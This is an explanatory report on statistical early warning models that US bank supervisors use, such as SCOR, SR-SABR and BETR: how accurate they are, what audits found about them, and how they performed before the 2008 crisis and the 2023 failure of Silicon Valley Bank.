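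In a test covering 1996 to 2000, about 30 percent of the banks in the top 2 percent of GMS scores received a rating of 3 or worse within five years, compared with 8 percent of banks in roughly the bottom four fifths. Failures were rare in both groups, but the relative difference was larger, with 0.76 percent of the high-scoring banks failing compared with 0.09 percent of the low-scoring ones.

The Federal Reserve had used its own model of interest rate risk, the Economic Value Model, since 1998. It groups a bank's assets and debts and estimates how much each group would change in value if interest rates suddenly rose by two percentage points. For example, if mortgages with 5 to 15 years to run would lose 7 percent of their value and made up 30 percent of a bank's assets, the loss on them would be 2.1 percent of the bank's assets, before counting any gain from the falling value of its debts.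 A 2004 study by Sierra and Yeager, cited by King and colleagues, found that the banks the model ranked as most exposed lost the most income and equity after rates rose.

### SR-SABR, the Federal Reserve's new model

SR-SABR, which took over from SEER with the reports for the end of 2005, stands for Supervision and Regulation Statistical Assessment of Bank Risk. According to the Federal Reserve's letter to its staff, it combines three models:

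- One estimates the probability that a bank rated 1 or 2 would get an adverse rating change if examiners visited in the next quarter.
- One does the same for banks rated 3, 4 or 5. A bank rated 5 can't fall any further, so for these banks an adverse change means staying at 5.
- One, the viability model, estimates the probability that a bank will fail or almost run out of capital within two years. This is SEER's old failure model.

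The two models of rating changes used seven financial ratios and seven inputs from supervision, all of which had helped to explain adverse ratings over the previous three years. SR-SABR combined these models with an older failure model, which reflected the last banking crisis before 2008. Given what happened in 2008, keeping the older model looks like a reasonable precaution.

The result is a letter from A to F (there is no E), which staff add to the bank's current rating. A bank rated 1A has the top rating and looks strong compared with all banks rated 1 or 2. A bank rated 1F also has the top rating, but the models place it among the weakest of that group. The letter makes it easy to see where the models' results differ from the examiners' ratings. The letter is relative, so an A means only that a bank looks better than others with similar ratings.

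The letter gives no figures for SR-SABR's accuracy, and there seems to be no published test of either SR-SABR or SCOR on the downgrades and failures of 2008 to 2012. However, an audit covers SCOR for the years just before the crisis.

### The audit of February 2009

*FDIC's Controls Related to the Offsite Review List* (2009), an audit by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General, covers the agency's watch list. A bank rated 1 or 2 went on the list if it reached the 35 percent threshold on SCOR or a related model, SCOR-Lag, or if its GMS score was at or above the 98th percentile.

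REST was not one of the criteria for the review list, so the tool most sensitive to construction lending could not trigger a review by itself. The hypothetical bank with the REST rating of 4.86 would have stayed off the list unless SCOR-Lag or GMS also flagged it. The FDIC gave REST ratings to examiners to help them plan their visits, which made sense for a test that projected three to seven years ahead.

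The December 2007 list contained 577 of about 8,500 insured institutions. The auditors checked 60 of them and found that staff had reviewed every one and followed the procedures. The problem was the banks that never got on the list:

| Banks | Number | Not flagged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Failed between January 2001 and July 2008, after a rating of 1 or 2 in that period | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Downgraded by two or more grades, 2002–07 | 223 | 151 (68%) |
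| Downgraded to 3 or worse, 1998–2007 (SCOR's flags only) | 2,281 | 2,011 (88%) |

For the top two rows, the auditors checked whether a bank had been on the list in any of the four quarters before its downgrade. The last row comes from an FDIC memorandum of February 2008, which also reports that SCOR flagged 832 banks and that examiners did not downgrade 562 of them. SCOR therefore caught 12 percent of downgrades, and 32 percent of its flags were correct, compared with 16 and 25 percent from 1993 to 2002.

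The FDIC objected that fraud had contributed to 7 of the 13 failures missing from the list, and that no model can detect trouble in accounts that a bank has falsified. It said another of the 13, the largest, had been closely watched through a separate programme for big institutions. Excluding these eight failures, the list caught 7 of 12, or 58 percent.

This is a fair account of what a statistical model can do, but it makes the list look better than it was. The FDIC removed only failures that the list had missed, and it did not say whether fraud was involved in any of the seven the list caught. The insurance fund also has to pay for a failure whether or not there was fraud. By the audit's estimates, the 20 failures would cost the fund about $10.4 billion, and the 13 missing from the list accounted for about 95 percent of that. IndyMac alone accounted for $8.9 billion. Without IndyMac, the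 other missed banks still accounted for about two thirds of the remaining cost.

Examiners were often late too. In the audit's table, five of the 20 banks still had a rating of 1 or 2 on the day they failed. First Heritage Bank kept a rating of 1 or 2 until a month before it failed in July 2008. Checking for flags in the year before a downgrade may be a weak test of early warning if the downgrade comes that late.

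### Warnings about the warning system

The FDIC had known since at least 2005 that the list was missing banks. That year, one of its teams looked at the 472 institutions then rated 3 or worse and found that 283 of them, or 60 percent, had not appeared on any list since June 2001. Some may already have had a 3 in 2001, which would have kept them off a list meant for sound banks. The team recommended that the FDIC also use trends in each bank's figures and the results of other models. The auditors found no evidence that anyone had acted on the recommendation.

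In February 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDIC had analysed SCOR's performance once but did not evaluate its monitoring systems regularly. The FDIC agreed to set up a programme of reviews, but had not carried any out when the Inspector General's staff finished their fieldwork. The staff also noted that SCOR's assumptions and methods had not changed since 2003. The FDIC said it completed a review of SCOR in December 2008, well into the crisis.

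The FDIC introduced a new tool to deal with fraud, the Internal Control Assessment Rating System (ICARuS), in May 2008. FDIC staff had studied eight years of bank failures and near-failures and found that many of the banks shared certain financial trends and management characteristics. ICARuS checks other banks for the same features and flags those that seem more susceptible to fraud. Officials told the auditors that using it together with SCOR improved the results, but the audit gives no figures. Because ICARuS is based on what past frauds had in common, it could miss a new kind of fraud.

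### A model that seems to have done much better

Whalen, an economist at the OCC, reached a far more favourable conclusion about models of this kind. In *A Hazard Model of CAMELS Downgrades of Low-Risk Community Banks* (2005), a statistical model predicted downgrades considerably better than two simple screens. Whalen then tested five versions on data from 2002 to 2007 in *Are Early Warning Models Still Useful Tools for Bank Supervisors?* (2010). The last test covered downgrades from April 2008 to March 2010, in the middle of the crisis.

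His models are *hazard models*, which estimate the time until an event, in this case a bank's downgrade to a rating of 3 or worse. A logit would only record whether a bank was downgraded within two years, but a hazard model also uses the timing. It can also include a bank that merged with another after nine months, by counting it as having gone nine months without a downgrade.

The version Whalen estimated on banks' 2002 accounts works like this:

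probability of no downgrade within two years = 0.9725^q

q = e^(sum of each input × its weight)

A bank with a q of 1 has a 2.75 percent chance of a downgrade, and a bank with a q of 5 has a 13 percent chance. An extra percentage point of loans that are at least 90 days late or no longer accruing interest raises q by about a quarter. If examiners have rated the bank's management worse than the bank as a whole, q roughly doubles.

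Whalen used each version to rank banks from riskiest to safest and put the top 500 on a watch list. On 2007 data, the 2002 version missed 31 percent of downgrades and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the banks that stayed sound. Both error rates were mostly in the low to mid 30s across all versions and years. The version estimated on 1997 accounts still missed only 35 percent of downgrades when Whalen applied it to 2007 data.

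The ratios that had predicted downgrades in the late 1990s still predicted them in the worst banking crisis since the 1980s, at least among small banks. This is evidence that the models were not badly out of date.

### Why the two records look so different

SCOR missed 88 percent of downgrades and Whalen's models missed about a third, but this doesn't mean that his were much better at telling weak banks from strong ones. Here are the counts, using this report's terms:

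| | SCOR, 1998–2007 | Whalen's 2002 version, on 2005 data | The same version, on 2007 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 832 | 500 | 500 |
| Downgraded | 2,281 | 50 | 282 |
| Flagged and downgraded | 270 | 32 | 195 |
| Share caught | 12% | 64% | 69% |
| Share of flags correct | 32% | 6% | 39% |
| Base rate | not given | 3.5% | 22% |

The biggest difference is the length of the lists. SCOR raised 832 flags over about nine years, while examiners downgraded 2,281 banks, so it would have missed at least 64 percent of them even if every flag had been correct. In the 2007 test, Whalen flagged 500 of 1,283 banks, or 39 percent, so choosing 500 at random would have caught 39 percent of the downgrades. Flagging the same share of all FDIC-insured institutions would have produced a list of about 3,300 names instead of 577.

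Whalen also reports results for shorter lists. With 300 banks flagged on the 2007 data, the share caught falls to 50 percent and the share of flags that are correct rises to 47 percent. Those 300 banks are still 23 percent of the banks in the test, a far larger share than SCOR flagged.

The error rates also have different denominators, because the FDIC divided false alarms by all flags and Whalen divided them by all the banks that stayed sound. Whalen's false alarm rate on the 2005 data was 34 percent. Calculated the FDIC's way, it was 94 percent (468 of 500 flags), compared with 68 percent for SCOR.

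Whalen also had an easier group of banks to work with. He tested only national banks with assets of no more than $1 billion, and he left out credit card banks and very new ones. SCOR also had to cover large banks and savings institutions, including IndyMac, a large savings institution. Most versions of Whalen's model also used the examiners' rating of management, while SCOR used no ratings.

Finally, Whalen counted a flag as correct if the bank was downgraded within two years. The tests of SCOR used the bank's next examination, and the audit looked back over four quarters. More banks are downgraded in two years than in one, so the longer period tends to raise the share of correct flags.

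Some of the false alarms from Whalen's model were early warnings. Of the 468 banks that the 2002 version wrongly flagged on 2005 data, examiners downgraded 66 in the year after the test period ended. The model also flagged 18 of the 24 banks in the test that had failed by June 2010. Examiners had downgraded only two of those 18 during the two-year test period, so the other 16 counted as false alarms. That is a good result for accounts from the height of the boom, but a supervisor at the time would have had to find those 18 among 500 flagged banks.

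The ranking also did not show how bad the crisis would be. It listed the 500 banks most at risk in both tests, but examiners downgraded 50 banks in the two years of the 2005 test and 282 in the two years of the 2007 test.

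## Whether newer methods and more data improved the predictions

The SEER models, SCOR and Whalen's hazard models all add up weighted inputs, most of them ratios from the Call Report. Two obvious ways to improve them are to replace the weighted sum with a more flexible method and to add information that the Call Report does not contain.

The case for flexible methods is that the same ratio can mean different things at different banks. High profits are usually a good sign, but Jagtiani and colleagues point out that they can be a warning at a new bank or one where more borrowers are falling behind. A plain weighted sum always counts high profits in a bank's favour.

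### Two inputs or forty-two

Jagtiani and colleagues compared three models, including the simple capital model that identified 30 of 38 weak banks in 1990. All three predicted whether a bank's capital would fall below 5.5 percent of its assets within a year, rather than predicting its rating or whether it would fail.

The simple model was a logit with two inputs, the bank's latest capital ratio and the recent change in it. The second model was also a logit, but a computer chose its 16 inputs from a list of 42. The third used *trait recognition*, a method geologists had used to look for oil. It rates each bank low, medium or high on each of the 42 inputs and then looks at combinations of three inputs. Combinations common among weak banks and rare among sound ones count as bad traits, and those with the opposite pattern count as good traits. The method flags a bank if its bad traits sufficiently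 outnumber its good ones.

The researchers built the models on 477 banks, of which 26 ran short of capital in 1989. They then tested them on the 499 banks of 1990:

| Model | Weak banks caught, 1989 (of 26) | Weak banks caught, 1990 (of 38) | Banks flagged, 1990 | Share of flags correct, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, 2 inputs | 14 | 30 | 122 | 25% |
| Logit, 16 inputs | 13 | 9 | 64 | 14% |
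| Trait recognition | 24 | 20 | 115 | 17% |

Trait recognition missed only two weak banks and raised no false alarms when tested on the banks used to build it. A year later, it missed nearly half of the weak banks. The method had only 26 weak banks to learn from and thousands of possible combinations to consider, so many of the traits it found were probably coincidences.

The larger logit did worst, although it included both of the simple model's inputs. Its list of flagged banks was shorter, which partly explains why it caught so few, but its flags were also correct less often. The other 14 inputs seem to have made the forecasts worse.

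The simple model's task was easy because capital ratios change slowly. If a bank's ratio has not changed recently, the published formula flags the bank when its capital is below about 6.3 percent of assets. This rule is close to a screen for banks just above the 5.5 percent line.

The result may not hold for other outcomes. Kolari, one of the four researchers, had worked on a 2002 study of national bank failures in which trait recognition beat a logit model out of sample.

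### Seven forecasts from the same ratios

In a much larger test, *Forecasting High-Risk Composite CAMELS Ratings*, Gaul, Jones and Uysal (2019) used data on about 6,000 national banks from 1984 to 2015 to predict whether a bank would have an examiners' rating of 3, 4 or 5 within the next four quarters. They seem to have included banks that already had such a rating, whose ratings are easy to predict, so their error rates are not comparable with SCOR's.

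They compared a logit with four kinds of *discriminant analysis*, the method that the first failure models used. The linear version assumes that the ratios of good banks and bad banks follow two bell curves with the same spread. The quadratic version lets the spreads differ, and the mixture version combines several bell curves for each group. The flexible version drops the assumption of a straight-line relationship, so an extra point of capital can matter much more to a weak bank than to a strong one.

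Gaul and colleagues also combined the five forecasts, both by taking a simple average and by fitting a second logit that weighted the five probabilities by how well they had predicted past ratings.

The first two columns of results below show the average share of bad ratings caught when the model wrongly flags 1 to 2 percent, or 5 to 10 percent, of the banks that stay sound. The last two show the errors at each method's chosen cut-off, averaged over 118 quarters of out-of-sample forecasts.

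| Method | Caught at 1–2% false alarms | Caught at 5–10% false alarms | Bad ratings missed at cut-off | Sound banks flagged at cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 39.0% | 64.7% | 26.8% | 26.5% |
| Linear discriminant | 32.2% | 61.8% | 26.2% | 28.8% |
| Quadratic discriminant | 26.1% | 56.5% | 28.4% | 30.4% |
| Mixture discriminant | 29.0% | 59.8% | 26.6% | 30.6% |
| Flexible discriminant | 37.6% | 64.5% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
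| Average of the five | 36.4% | 63.2% | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| Logit combination of the five | 41.9% | 66.1% | 25.6% | 25.7% |

The first column is most relevant to a supervisor with limited staff. There, the best combination beats the plain logit by 2.9 percentage points, so it would find about three more of every 100 banks heading for a bad rating. With a longer list, the gain falls to 1.4 points.

The flexible method misses fewer bad ratings, mainly because its cut-off is lower and it therefore flags more banks. Gaul and colleagues set the cut-offs by assuming that a missed bank is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a figure they call arbitrary. They concluded that the logit was close to adequate and that the gain from combining forecasts might not outweigh the drawbacks.

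The methods' errors also rose and fell together, and changing the method did not help much. Just before the 2008 crisis, the methods missed about 45 to 65 percent of bad ratings, and during the crisis all of them missed far fewer. Gaul and colleagues suggest that before the crisis examiners were giving bad ratings for reasons the ratios did not reflect. Collier and colleagues explained SCOR's decline in the 1990s the same way. The fixed cut-off may again be part of the cause, since false alarms were low before the crisis and rose during it.

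The test does not rule out better predictions from newer techniques. Four of the five methods belong to one family, and all five used the same short list of inputs, so the flexible methods had few combinations of inputs to find. Gaul and colleagues did not test neural networks or *tree ensembles*, which average the results of many branching sets of yes-or-no questions.

### Machine learning and bank failures

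Researchers who study bank distress and failure are more optimistic about these techniques. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) reports in its literature review that tree ensembles are significantly more accurate than logistic regression. The paper's own network is far more complex, but it depends most on return on assets, a measure of profitability, which was already among the strongest predictors in Martin's 1977 logit model.

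Several recent studies that predict bank failures have very few failures to work with. *Enhancing Bankruptcy Prediction of Banks through Advanced Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) uses 21 failed banks in Turkey and 43 failed rural banks in Indonesia. The Indonesian sample has as many surviving banks as failed ones, so it can make a model look more accurate than it is, as the matched samples of the 1970s did.

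*Failing Banks* (2025) uses ordinary regression and includes more failures by starting in 1863. Its historical tests estimate the model on an early period, such as 1863 to 1873, and then forecast later failures. The chance that the model gave a failing bank a higher risk than a surviving one ranged from 64 to 91 percent, which is equivalent to 36 down to 9 percent on the power-curve scale, where a smaller area is better. Regression can evidently predict failures well, but its accuracy depends heavily on the period and the inputs.

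Dixit (2026), in *Beyond CAMELS ratios*, works around the shortage of failures by not training on them. His system looks for banks whose Call Reports are unusual compared with those of their peers, much as the OCC's Anomaly Severity Ranking System did in 1975. It is *unsupervised*, which in machine learning means that its data has no labels showing which past banks turned out badly.

In the clearest out-of-sample result, a version trained on data up to the end of 2018 identified Silicon Valley Bank and the other banks that failed in 2023 several quarters before they failed. This is encouraging, because none of its training data came from the period of rising interest rates that brought those banks down. But Dixit proposes a long list, a tenth of nearly 5,000 institutions. That is about 500 names, close to the size of the FDIC's list in December 2007. He also left five fraud cases, the hardest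 kind to catch, out of his main test.

None of these studies of bank failure shows whether machine learning would find more of the 2-rated banks that are about to be downgraded to 3. Those banks are harder to spot than failing banks.

### What share prices add

Investors can react to bad news on the day it appears, while a Call Report comes out once a quarter. Krainer and Lopez (2003), cited by Jagtiani and colleagues, found that share prices moved at least nine months before supervisors changed their ratings of the companies that own banks.

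In a 2003 article in the FDIC's *Banking Review*, Timothy Curry, Peter Elmer and Gary Fissel tested whether such signals would improve a model. They studied publicly traded banks and savings institutions that examiners downgraded between 1988 and 1995. Over the two years before a downgrade to 3, the average share price fell from $15.42 to $9.91. Before a downgrade to 4 or 5, it fell from $12.20 to $5.97. Prices also became more volatile as the downgrade approached.

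So the market often noticed something. But investors read the same Call Reports as supervisors, and a falling share price is of little use to a model that already has the figures behind it. To see what the market added, Curry and colleagues fitted logits with different sets of inputs to the downgraded institutions and 151 that stayed sound. This is how many downgrades each version identified a year ahead:

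| Inputs | Downgraded to 3 (of 84) | Downgraded to 4 or 5 (of 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 61 | 102 |
| Market data | 45 | 81 |
| Accounts and market data | 61 | 105 |
| Accounts and management rating | 60 | 105 |
| All of these | 62 | 106 |

Adding market data to the accounting data did not improve predictions of downgrades to a 3. It produced three more correct predictions of downgrades to a 4 or 5, as many as adding the examiners' last management rating did. Some of the banks downgraded to a 4 or 5 already had a 3, so supervisors were watching them anyway.

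These results are in-sample because Curry and colleagues had too few banks for a separate test. In-sample tests usually favour extra inputs, and the market data had the further advantage of being one quarter newer than the accounts. The lack of any improvement for banks heading for a rating of 3 is therefore fairly convincing, while the small gain for the weaker group might not appear in a test on new data. The method also works only for banks with traded shares, which rules out many small banks.

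### Asking examiners how banks lend

A Call Report shows how many of a bank's loans have gone bad but not how carelessly the bank is making new ones. Since 1995 FDIC examiners have filled in a questionnaire about the bank's lending practices at the end of each examination. They rate the risk in these practices as low, medium or high, and record how often the bank takes risks such as lending outside its area or failing to charge riskier borrowers more.

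O'Keefe, Olin and Richardson (2003), in *Bank Loan Underwriting Practices*, tested whether the answers would help predict ratings. They had 6,937 questionnaires from 1995 to 2002 and compared four models:

1. SCOR's 12 ratios and the growth of personal income in the bank's state
2. the same, plus the questionnaire
3. the same, plus the questionnaire and the bank's current ratings
4. the same, plus the current ratings but not the questionnaire

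Out of sample, the second model predicted the next year's ratings more accurately than the first, so adding the questionnaire to the ratios helped. But the third and fourth models were about equally accurate, so the questionnaire added very little once a model had the current ratings.

This is unsurprising, because the same examiners fill in the questionnaire and propose the rating on the same visit. If they find careless lending, they can reflect it in both.

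The test may still understate what the questionnaire could do. O'Keefe and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by rounding each forecast to a whole rating and counting how many were right. A model that includes the current rating can score well on this measure just by predicting no change. The figures do not show how many downgrades each model correctly predicted, which would matter most to a supervisor.

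The questionnaire also helped to predict late loans and foreclosed property, which are more objective measures than a rating. Banks with riskier lending practices later had more of both, even after O'Keefe and colleagues allowed for the banks' earlier accounts. They argue that adding the questionnaire would make SCOR more accurate, since SCOR leaves out past ratings, and that supervisors can also use it to identify what is wrong with a bank. One drawback is that a bank typically had a new questionnaire only every two or three years, because the FDIC alternated examinations with state agencies, which did not use the form.

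### Forecasts of the local economy

The Federal Reserve had found that adding current state economic data to SEER did not improve its forecasts. O'Keefe and Wilcox instead tried forecasts of state growth over the coming year, in a model that predicted ratings one to two years ahead.

The growth forecasts were statistically significant in 87 of 96 quarters from 1984 to 2007. They improved the model's fit about as much as the capital ratio did, but much less than loans no longer accruing interest. They may have helped here because of the longer horizon, since a slowdown that has not started cannot show up in late loans. However, one of the nine quarters in which they were not significant was in 2007, when the model was predicting 2008 ratings. O'Keefe and Wilcox based their growth forecasts only on each state's past growth, which gives little warning of a sudden crash.

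### The target moves

All the models that predict ratings depend on examiners judging next year's banks roughly as they judged last year's. O'Keefe and Wilcox checked this by estimating the weights behind examiners' ratings separately for each quarter from 1984 to 2009. They used SCOR's 12 ratios and recent state growth, with data on about 4,000 banks per quarter.

They kept the weights confidential but published how each one changed relative to its 1984 value. The weight on income was fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 12 percent of its 1984 value, compared with 87 percent for capital. The weight on capital was high around 1990, when many banks were in trouble, then shrank fairly steadily until 2008 and partly recovered during the crisis. The weight on loan-loss allowances, or reserves, also varied a great deal.

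A model estimated in a year when examiners gave capital a lot of weight will therefore rate thinly capitalised banks too harshly a few years later, and one estimated in the mid-2000s would have rated them too leniently in 2009. SCOR's quarterly updates only partly solve this problem. A more flexible method would have the same problem, since it would only fit the old standards more closely.

The estimates cannot show whether examiners stopped caring about capital during the boom. Weights can change because examiners have changed their standards or because the ratios have started to move together differently. The correlation between banks' average capital and average income, for instance, went from +0.30 in 1984–93 to −0.11 in 1999–2009. Things missing from the model, such as lending standards, may also have changed. O'Keefe and Wilcox do not try to separate these causes.

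In the longer-range model, capital was almost always a significant predictor of ratings, but the loan-loss allowance usually was not. The allowance's estimated effect is so imprecise that much of its movement from quarter to quarter may be noise.

The weights on capital, late loans and allowances were all higher when the national economy had been growing slowly. If examiners become stricter in a downturn, a model estimated in good times will predict too few downgrades just as they start to rise.

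The 2026 proposal to revise CAMELS could change the target much more abruptly. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) describes it as the first major revision since 1996. American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul* reports that it would redefine the composite ratings and remove reputational risk. Sullivan & Cromwell note that it would also reduce the influence of management on the other component ratings. If the agencies adopt it, for the first year SCOR will forecast new-style ratings with weights estimated on old-style ones. Methods that need many years of data would probably take longer to adjust.

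### Training on ratings or on failures

A model trained on ratings also reproduces the examiners' mistakes. Suppose that 300 banks lend heavily to builders while property prices are rising, and that examiners leave 290 of them with a rating of 2, which counts as sound. The model will then give construction lending little weight. Its forecasts of the next year's ratings will look accurate until the loans go bad, because the same examiners will still be making the same judgment.

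This is a real concern, since some of the banks in the FDIC's 2009 audit kept good ratings until they failed. But a model trained on ratings also benefits from what examiners know. Berger and Davies (1998), cited by O'Keefe and Wilcox, found that ratings tended to reflect private information that reached banks' share prices only later.

Training a model on bank failures avoids depending on examiners' opinions, but failures are rare and come in waves. Dixit counts 556 failed institutions from 2002 to 2025, but his test on the last ten of those years includes only 21. Twenty-one failures are too few to estimate a new model, so for long periods modellers have to rely on data from the previous crisis, as the Federal Reserve did with SEER's failure model.

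Successful supervision makes both kinds of training harder. If supervisors act on a warning and the bank recovers, the data will show bad ratios followed by recovery. O'Keefe and Wilcox point out that if this happened often enough, the ratios would stop predicting trouble, and a model estimated on the new data would no longer give the warnings that had worked.

Some models predict an outcome between a rating and a failure. Jagtiani and colleagues used a shortage of capital, which does not depend on an examiner's overall opinion and is far more common than failure. In a single year, 38 of their 499 banks fell short. The later rise in bad loans that O'Keefe and colleagues predicted has similar advantages. But banks report their own capital and bad loans, so a bank that hides its losses would appear sound in the training data.

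## Model scores in examination planning, and the bank failures of 2023

The Federal Reserve's newest models, called Bank Exams Tailored to Risk (BETR), also predict outcomes that fall between a bad rating and a failure, such as a severe loss. Examiners mainly use BETR to decide how much work to do on each part of a bank when an examination is due, whereas staff used SEER and SCOR to pick out banks to review before the next examination.

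BETR grew out of a 2015 trial called the Outlier Project. The Federal Reserve made it official policy in June 2019 with a letter to supervisory staff, *Bank Exams Tailored to Risk (BETR)* (2019). The letter applies to state-chartered banks under the Federal Reserve's supervision with total assets below $100 billion. The aim was to spend more hours on a bank's high-risk activities and fewer on its low-risk ones, which also reduces the burden on the bank.

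### From a score to a work plan

BETR has separate models for ten kinds of risk. The six financial models cover capital, earnings, liquidity, credit, investment securities and interest rates. The other four cover management, operations, fiduciary services (looking after clients' money) and compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. In early 2025 the Federal Reserve was still developing an eleventh model, for information technology and cybersecurity.

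The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, describes the process in the Federal Reserve OIG's *The Bank Exams Tailored to Risk Process Promotes Risk-Focused Supervision* (2025). For each kind of risk, it goes roughly like this:

1. A model puts the bank in a low, moderate or high tier.
2. Automatic rules can raise the tier. Some are part of the model from the start and cover things the data measure badly. The Federal Reserve adds others later, when markets change or it learns something from a bank in trouble.
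3. Examiners can override the tier in either direction, but they have to write down why.
4. The final tier comes with a range of suggested hours and a set of procedures. Examiners can change both, and they must explain themselves if the total hours differ from the suggestion by 10 percent or more.

In the high tier, examiners carry out all the standard procedures and check individual transactions. In the low tier, they do far fewer checks, mostly to confirm that the risk is low.

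The tier is a forecast of how the bank would do over the next 12 to 24 months if market conditions were bad. Like the FDIC's real estate stress test, it does not estimate how likely bad conditions are. Bondarenko, Henderson and Nankivel (2020), in *Improved Risk Identification Helps Tailor Examinations to Banks' Risk Levels*, give examples for credit risk. The inputs might include late loans, write-offs, fast loan growth, noncore funding, and heavy lending to builders or farmers. The outcome to predict might be a *Texas ratio* among the worst tenth of all banks:

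Texas ratio = (bad loans + foreclosed property) / (tangible equity + loan-loss reserves)

A bank with $9 million of bad loans, $3 million of foreclosed property, $50 million of tangible equity and $10 million of reserves has a Texas ratio of 12/60, or 20 percent.

Earlier modellers had few cases to learn from in good years, when failures and downgrades almost disappear. Using the worst tenth of banks as the outcome solves this problem because it provides cases every quarter. But the worst tenth in a good year may be sound. The Federal Reserve partly deals with this by concentrating on how banks performed in unfavourable markets.

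Outsiders can't easily tell how accurate the tiers are. The Federal Reserve tested the models on data from past banking cycles, but its letter doesn't include the results. Bondarenko and colleagues show that the models would have put more small banks in the high and moderate tiers in 2007 than in 2018, although the median bank's return on assets was about 1.1 percent in both years. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Federal Reserve had used the 2008 crisis to test the models, so they were likely to rate banks as risky in 2007.

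A wrong tier can also do more damage than a wrong flag. If SCOR missed a bank, examiners still gave it a normal examination when one was due, but if BETR wrongly puts a bank's liquidity in the low tier, examiners spend less time on liquidity and are less likely to find the mistake. As a partial safeguard, the letter makes the size of the cutback depend in part on how well the model for that risk did in tests.

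BETR is also a surveillance tool. Staff review the tiers every quarter, and if a bank's tier changes to high, they are supposed to respond, in some cases with an examination. The Federal Reserve runs it alongside a watch list and an early warning model for banks and their holding companies. But Bondarenko and colleagues stress that BETR does not set ratings or predict whether a bank will survive.

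### How often examiners disagree with the model

The Federal Reserve OIG's 2025 review is the best public evidence on how examiners use BETR. It looked at full examinations that the Federal Reserve Banks of New York, Kansas City and San Francisco led in 2022 and 2023 at community banks, which have assets under $10 billion. It covered only credit and liquidity risk and did not test whether the models were accurate.

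Examiners raised the credit tier in 24 percent of these examinations, usually because the bank had a lot of farm or commercial real estate loans, and lowered it in 4 percent. They raised the liquidity tier in 14 percent, often because interest rates were rising. The credit figure might have been higher, since the Federal Reserve had told examiners in 2022 to put certain banks with heavy real estate lending in at least the moderate tier.

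Examiners were six times as likely to raise the credit tier as to lower it, which could mean that the model underestimates credit risk or that examiners find it safer to be cautious. One examiner told the OIG that their Reserve Bank had an informal policy of never lowering a tier. The review did not compare what later happened at the banks where examiners overrode the model with what happened at the others, so it does not settle the question.

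The suggested hours were even less binding. In at least half of the examinations, the hours spent on credit and on liquidity differed from the suggested hours by 10 percent or more. Kansas City often used fewer hours in total because its examiners were experienced, while San Francisco often used more on credit because its banks were unusual or complex. Of the 16 examination staff interviewed, two felt some pressure to accept the tiers and one felt some pressure to accept the hours. Some recalled more pressure when BETR was new.

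The models do not account for unusual business models or novel activities such as dealing in crypto-assets. Five of the 18 examinations the OIG studied closely were at banks with unusual business models. In all five, examiners thought some of the tiers were too low and raised them. The process worked in these cases, but only because the examiners knew the banks well enough to distrust the model.

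Examiners also need to know what the model includes, or they may raise a tier for a risk it has already counted. The Federal Reserve keeps a document that lists the inputs and automatic rules for each risk. None of the examination staff mentioned this document when the OIG asked what guidance they had.

In the 18 examinations, a low tier did not seem to make examiners less willing to criticise a bank or downgrade it. But a review of examination files can't reveal problems that nobody spent time looking for.

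### A bank that BETR was never tested on

Silicon Valley Bank, in Santa Clara, California, served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion at the end of 2021. At the end of 2022, 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured because they were above the deposit insurance limit of $250,000 per depositor.

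The bank had put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rise, these bonds lose market value because newer bonds pay more. A bank can leave the loss out of its reported capital if it classifies the bonds as *held to maturity*, meaning it intends to keep them until they are repaid. But if it has to sell the bonds to repay depositors, the loss reduces its reported capital.

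According to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), unrealised losses on the bank's held-to-maturity bonds rose from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later, when its reported equity was $15.5 billion. Supervisors could see without inside information that the bank was unusual. Its Uniform Bank Performance Report, the successor to the OCC's peer comparisons of 1975, showed that held-to-maturity bonds were almost six times as large a share of its assets as at similar banks.

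Until mid-2021 the team that supervised the bank used BETR to plan its work. The model's recommended total was 4,870 hours for 2019 and 3,920 for 2020, when the bank's assets passed $100 billion. Only 50 of those hours each year, about 1 percent, were for liquidity. The team spent far more time than recommended, 7,919 hours in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, but less than it had when the bank was smaller. After the bank moved to the Federal Reserve's large-bank group, the hours rose to 24,719 in 2022.

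The Federal Reserve had built BETR for community banks. An official told the OIG that the Federal Reserve had checked the models against what happened to community banks around 2008 but had never tested them on regional banks, because there were too few. Some staff thought they could challenge the suggested hours, while others thought they had to accept them, and one staff member called the hours "a detrimental handcuff".

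The examiners did see a problem with liquidity in March 2019, when they reported that the bank depended on deposits from private equity and venture capital firms, which could be volatile at short notice. They told the bank to improve how it managed liquidity risk. But they still gave liquidity the top rating of 1 every year from 2017 to 2021, and in 2021 they pointed out that liquid assets made up 51 percent of the total. They seem to have given more weight to the assets the bank could sell than to how quickly its depositors could leave. When the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve ranked the bank as low risk because its customers were technology companies rather than hotels and restaurants. Supervisors then cancelled five planned examinations.

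### Fifteen months of warnings

More warnings followed once interest rates became a concern. This timeline combines the OIG's findings with the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* and another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision of the bank:

| Date | Warning | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | An internal report noted that the bank had exceeded its own limit on interest rate risk | Issued six findings on liquidity planning; considered downgrades but postponed the ratings |
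| Early 2022 | The bank started to fail a quarterly earnings screen | Reviewed governance, and issued three urgent findings in May |
| June 2022 | A special report listed the bank among those with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital; its holding company was on the watch list, with a warning that a downgrade was likely | Did not start a review of interest rate risk |
| August 2022 | | Lowered the composite and management ratings from 2 to 3, and liquidity from 1 to 2 |
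| Late 2022 | The bank started to fail the liquidity screen; clients had moved out a net $49 billion since January | Told the bank that its interest rate models were unreliable; planned to lower its market-risk rating to 3, but not until early 2023 |
| February 14, 2023 | Staff used the bank as an example in a briefing to the Federal Reserve's Board on rising rates | The briefing was for information only |
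| March 9 | Customers withdrew $42 billion | |
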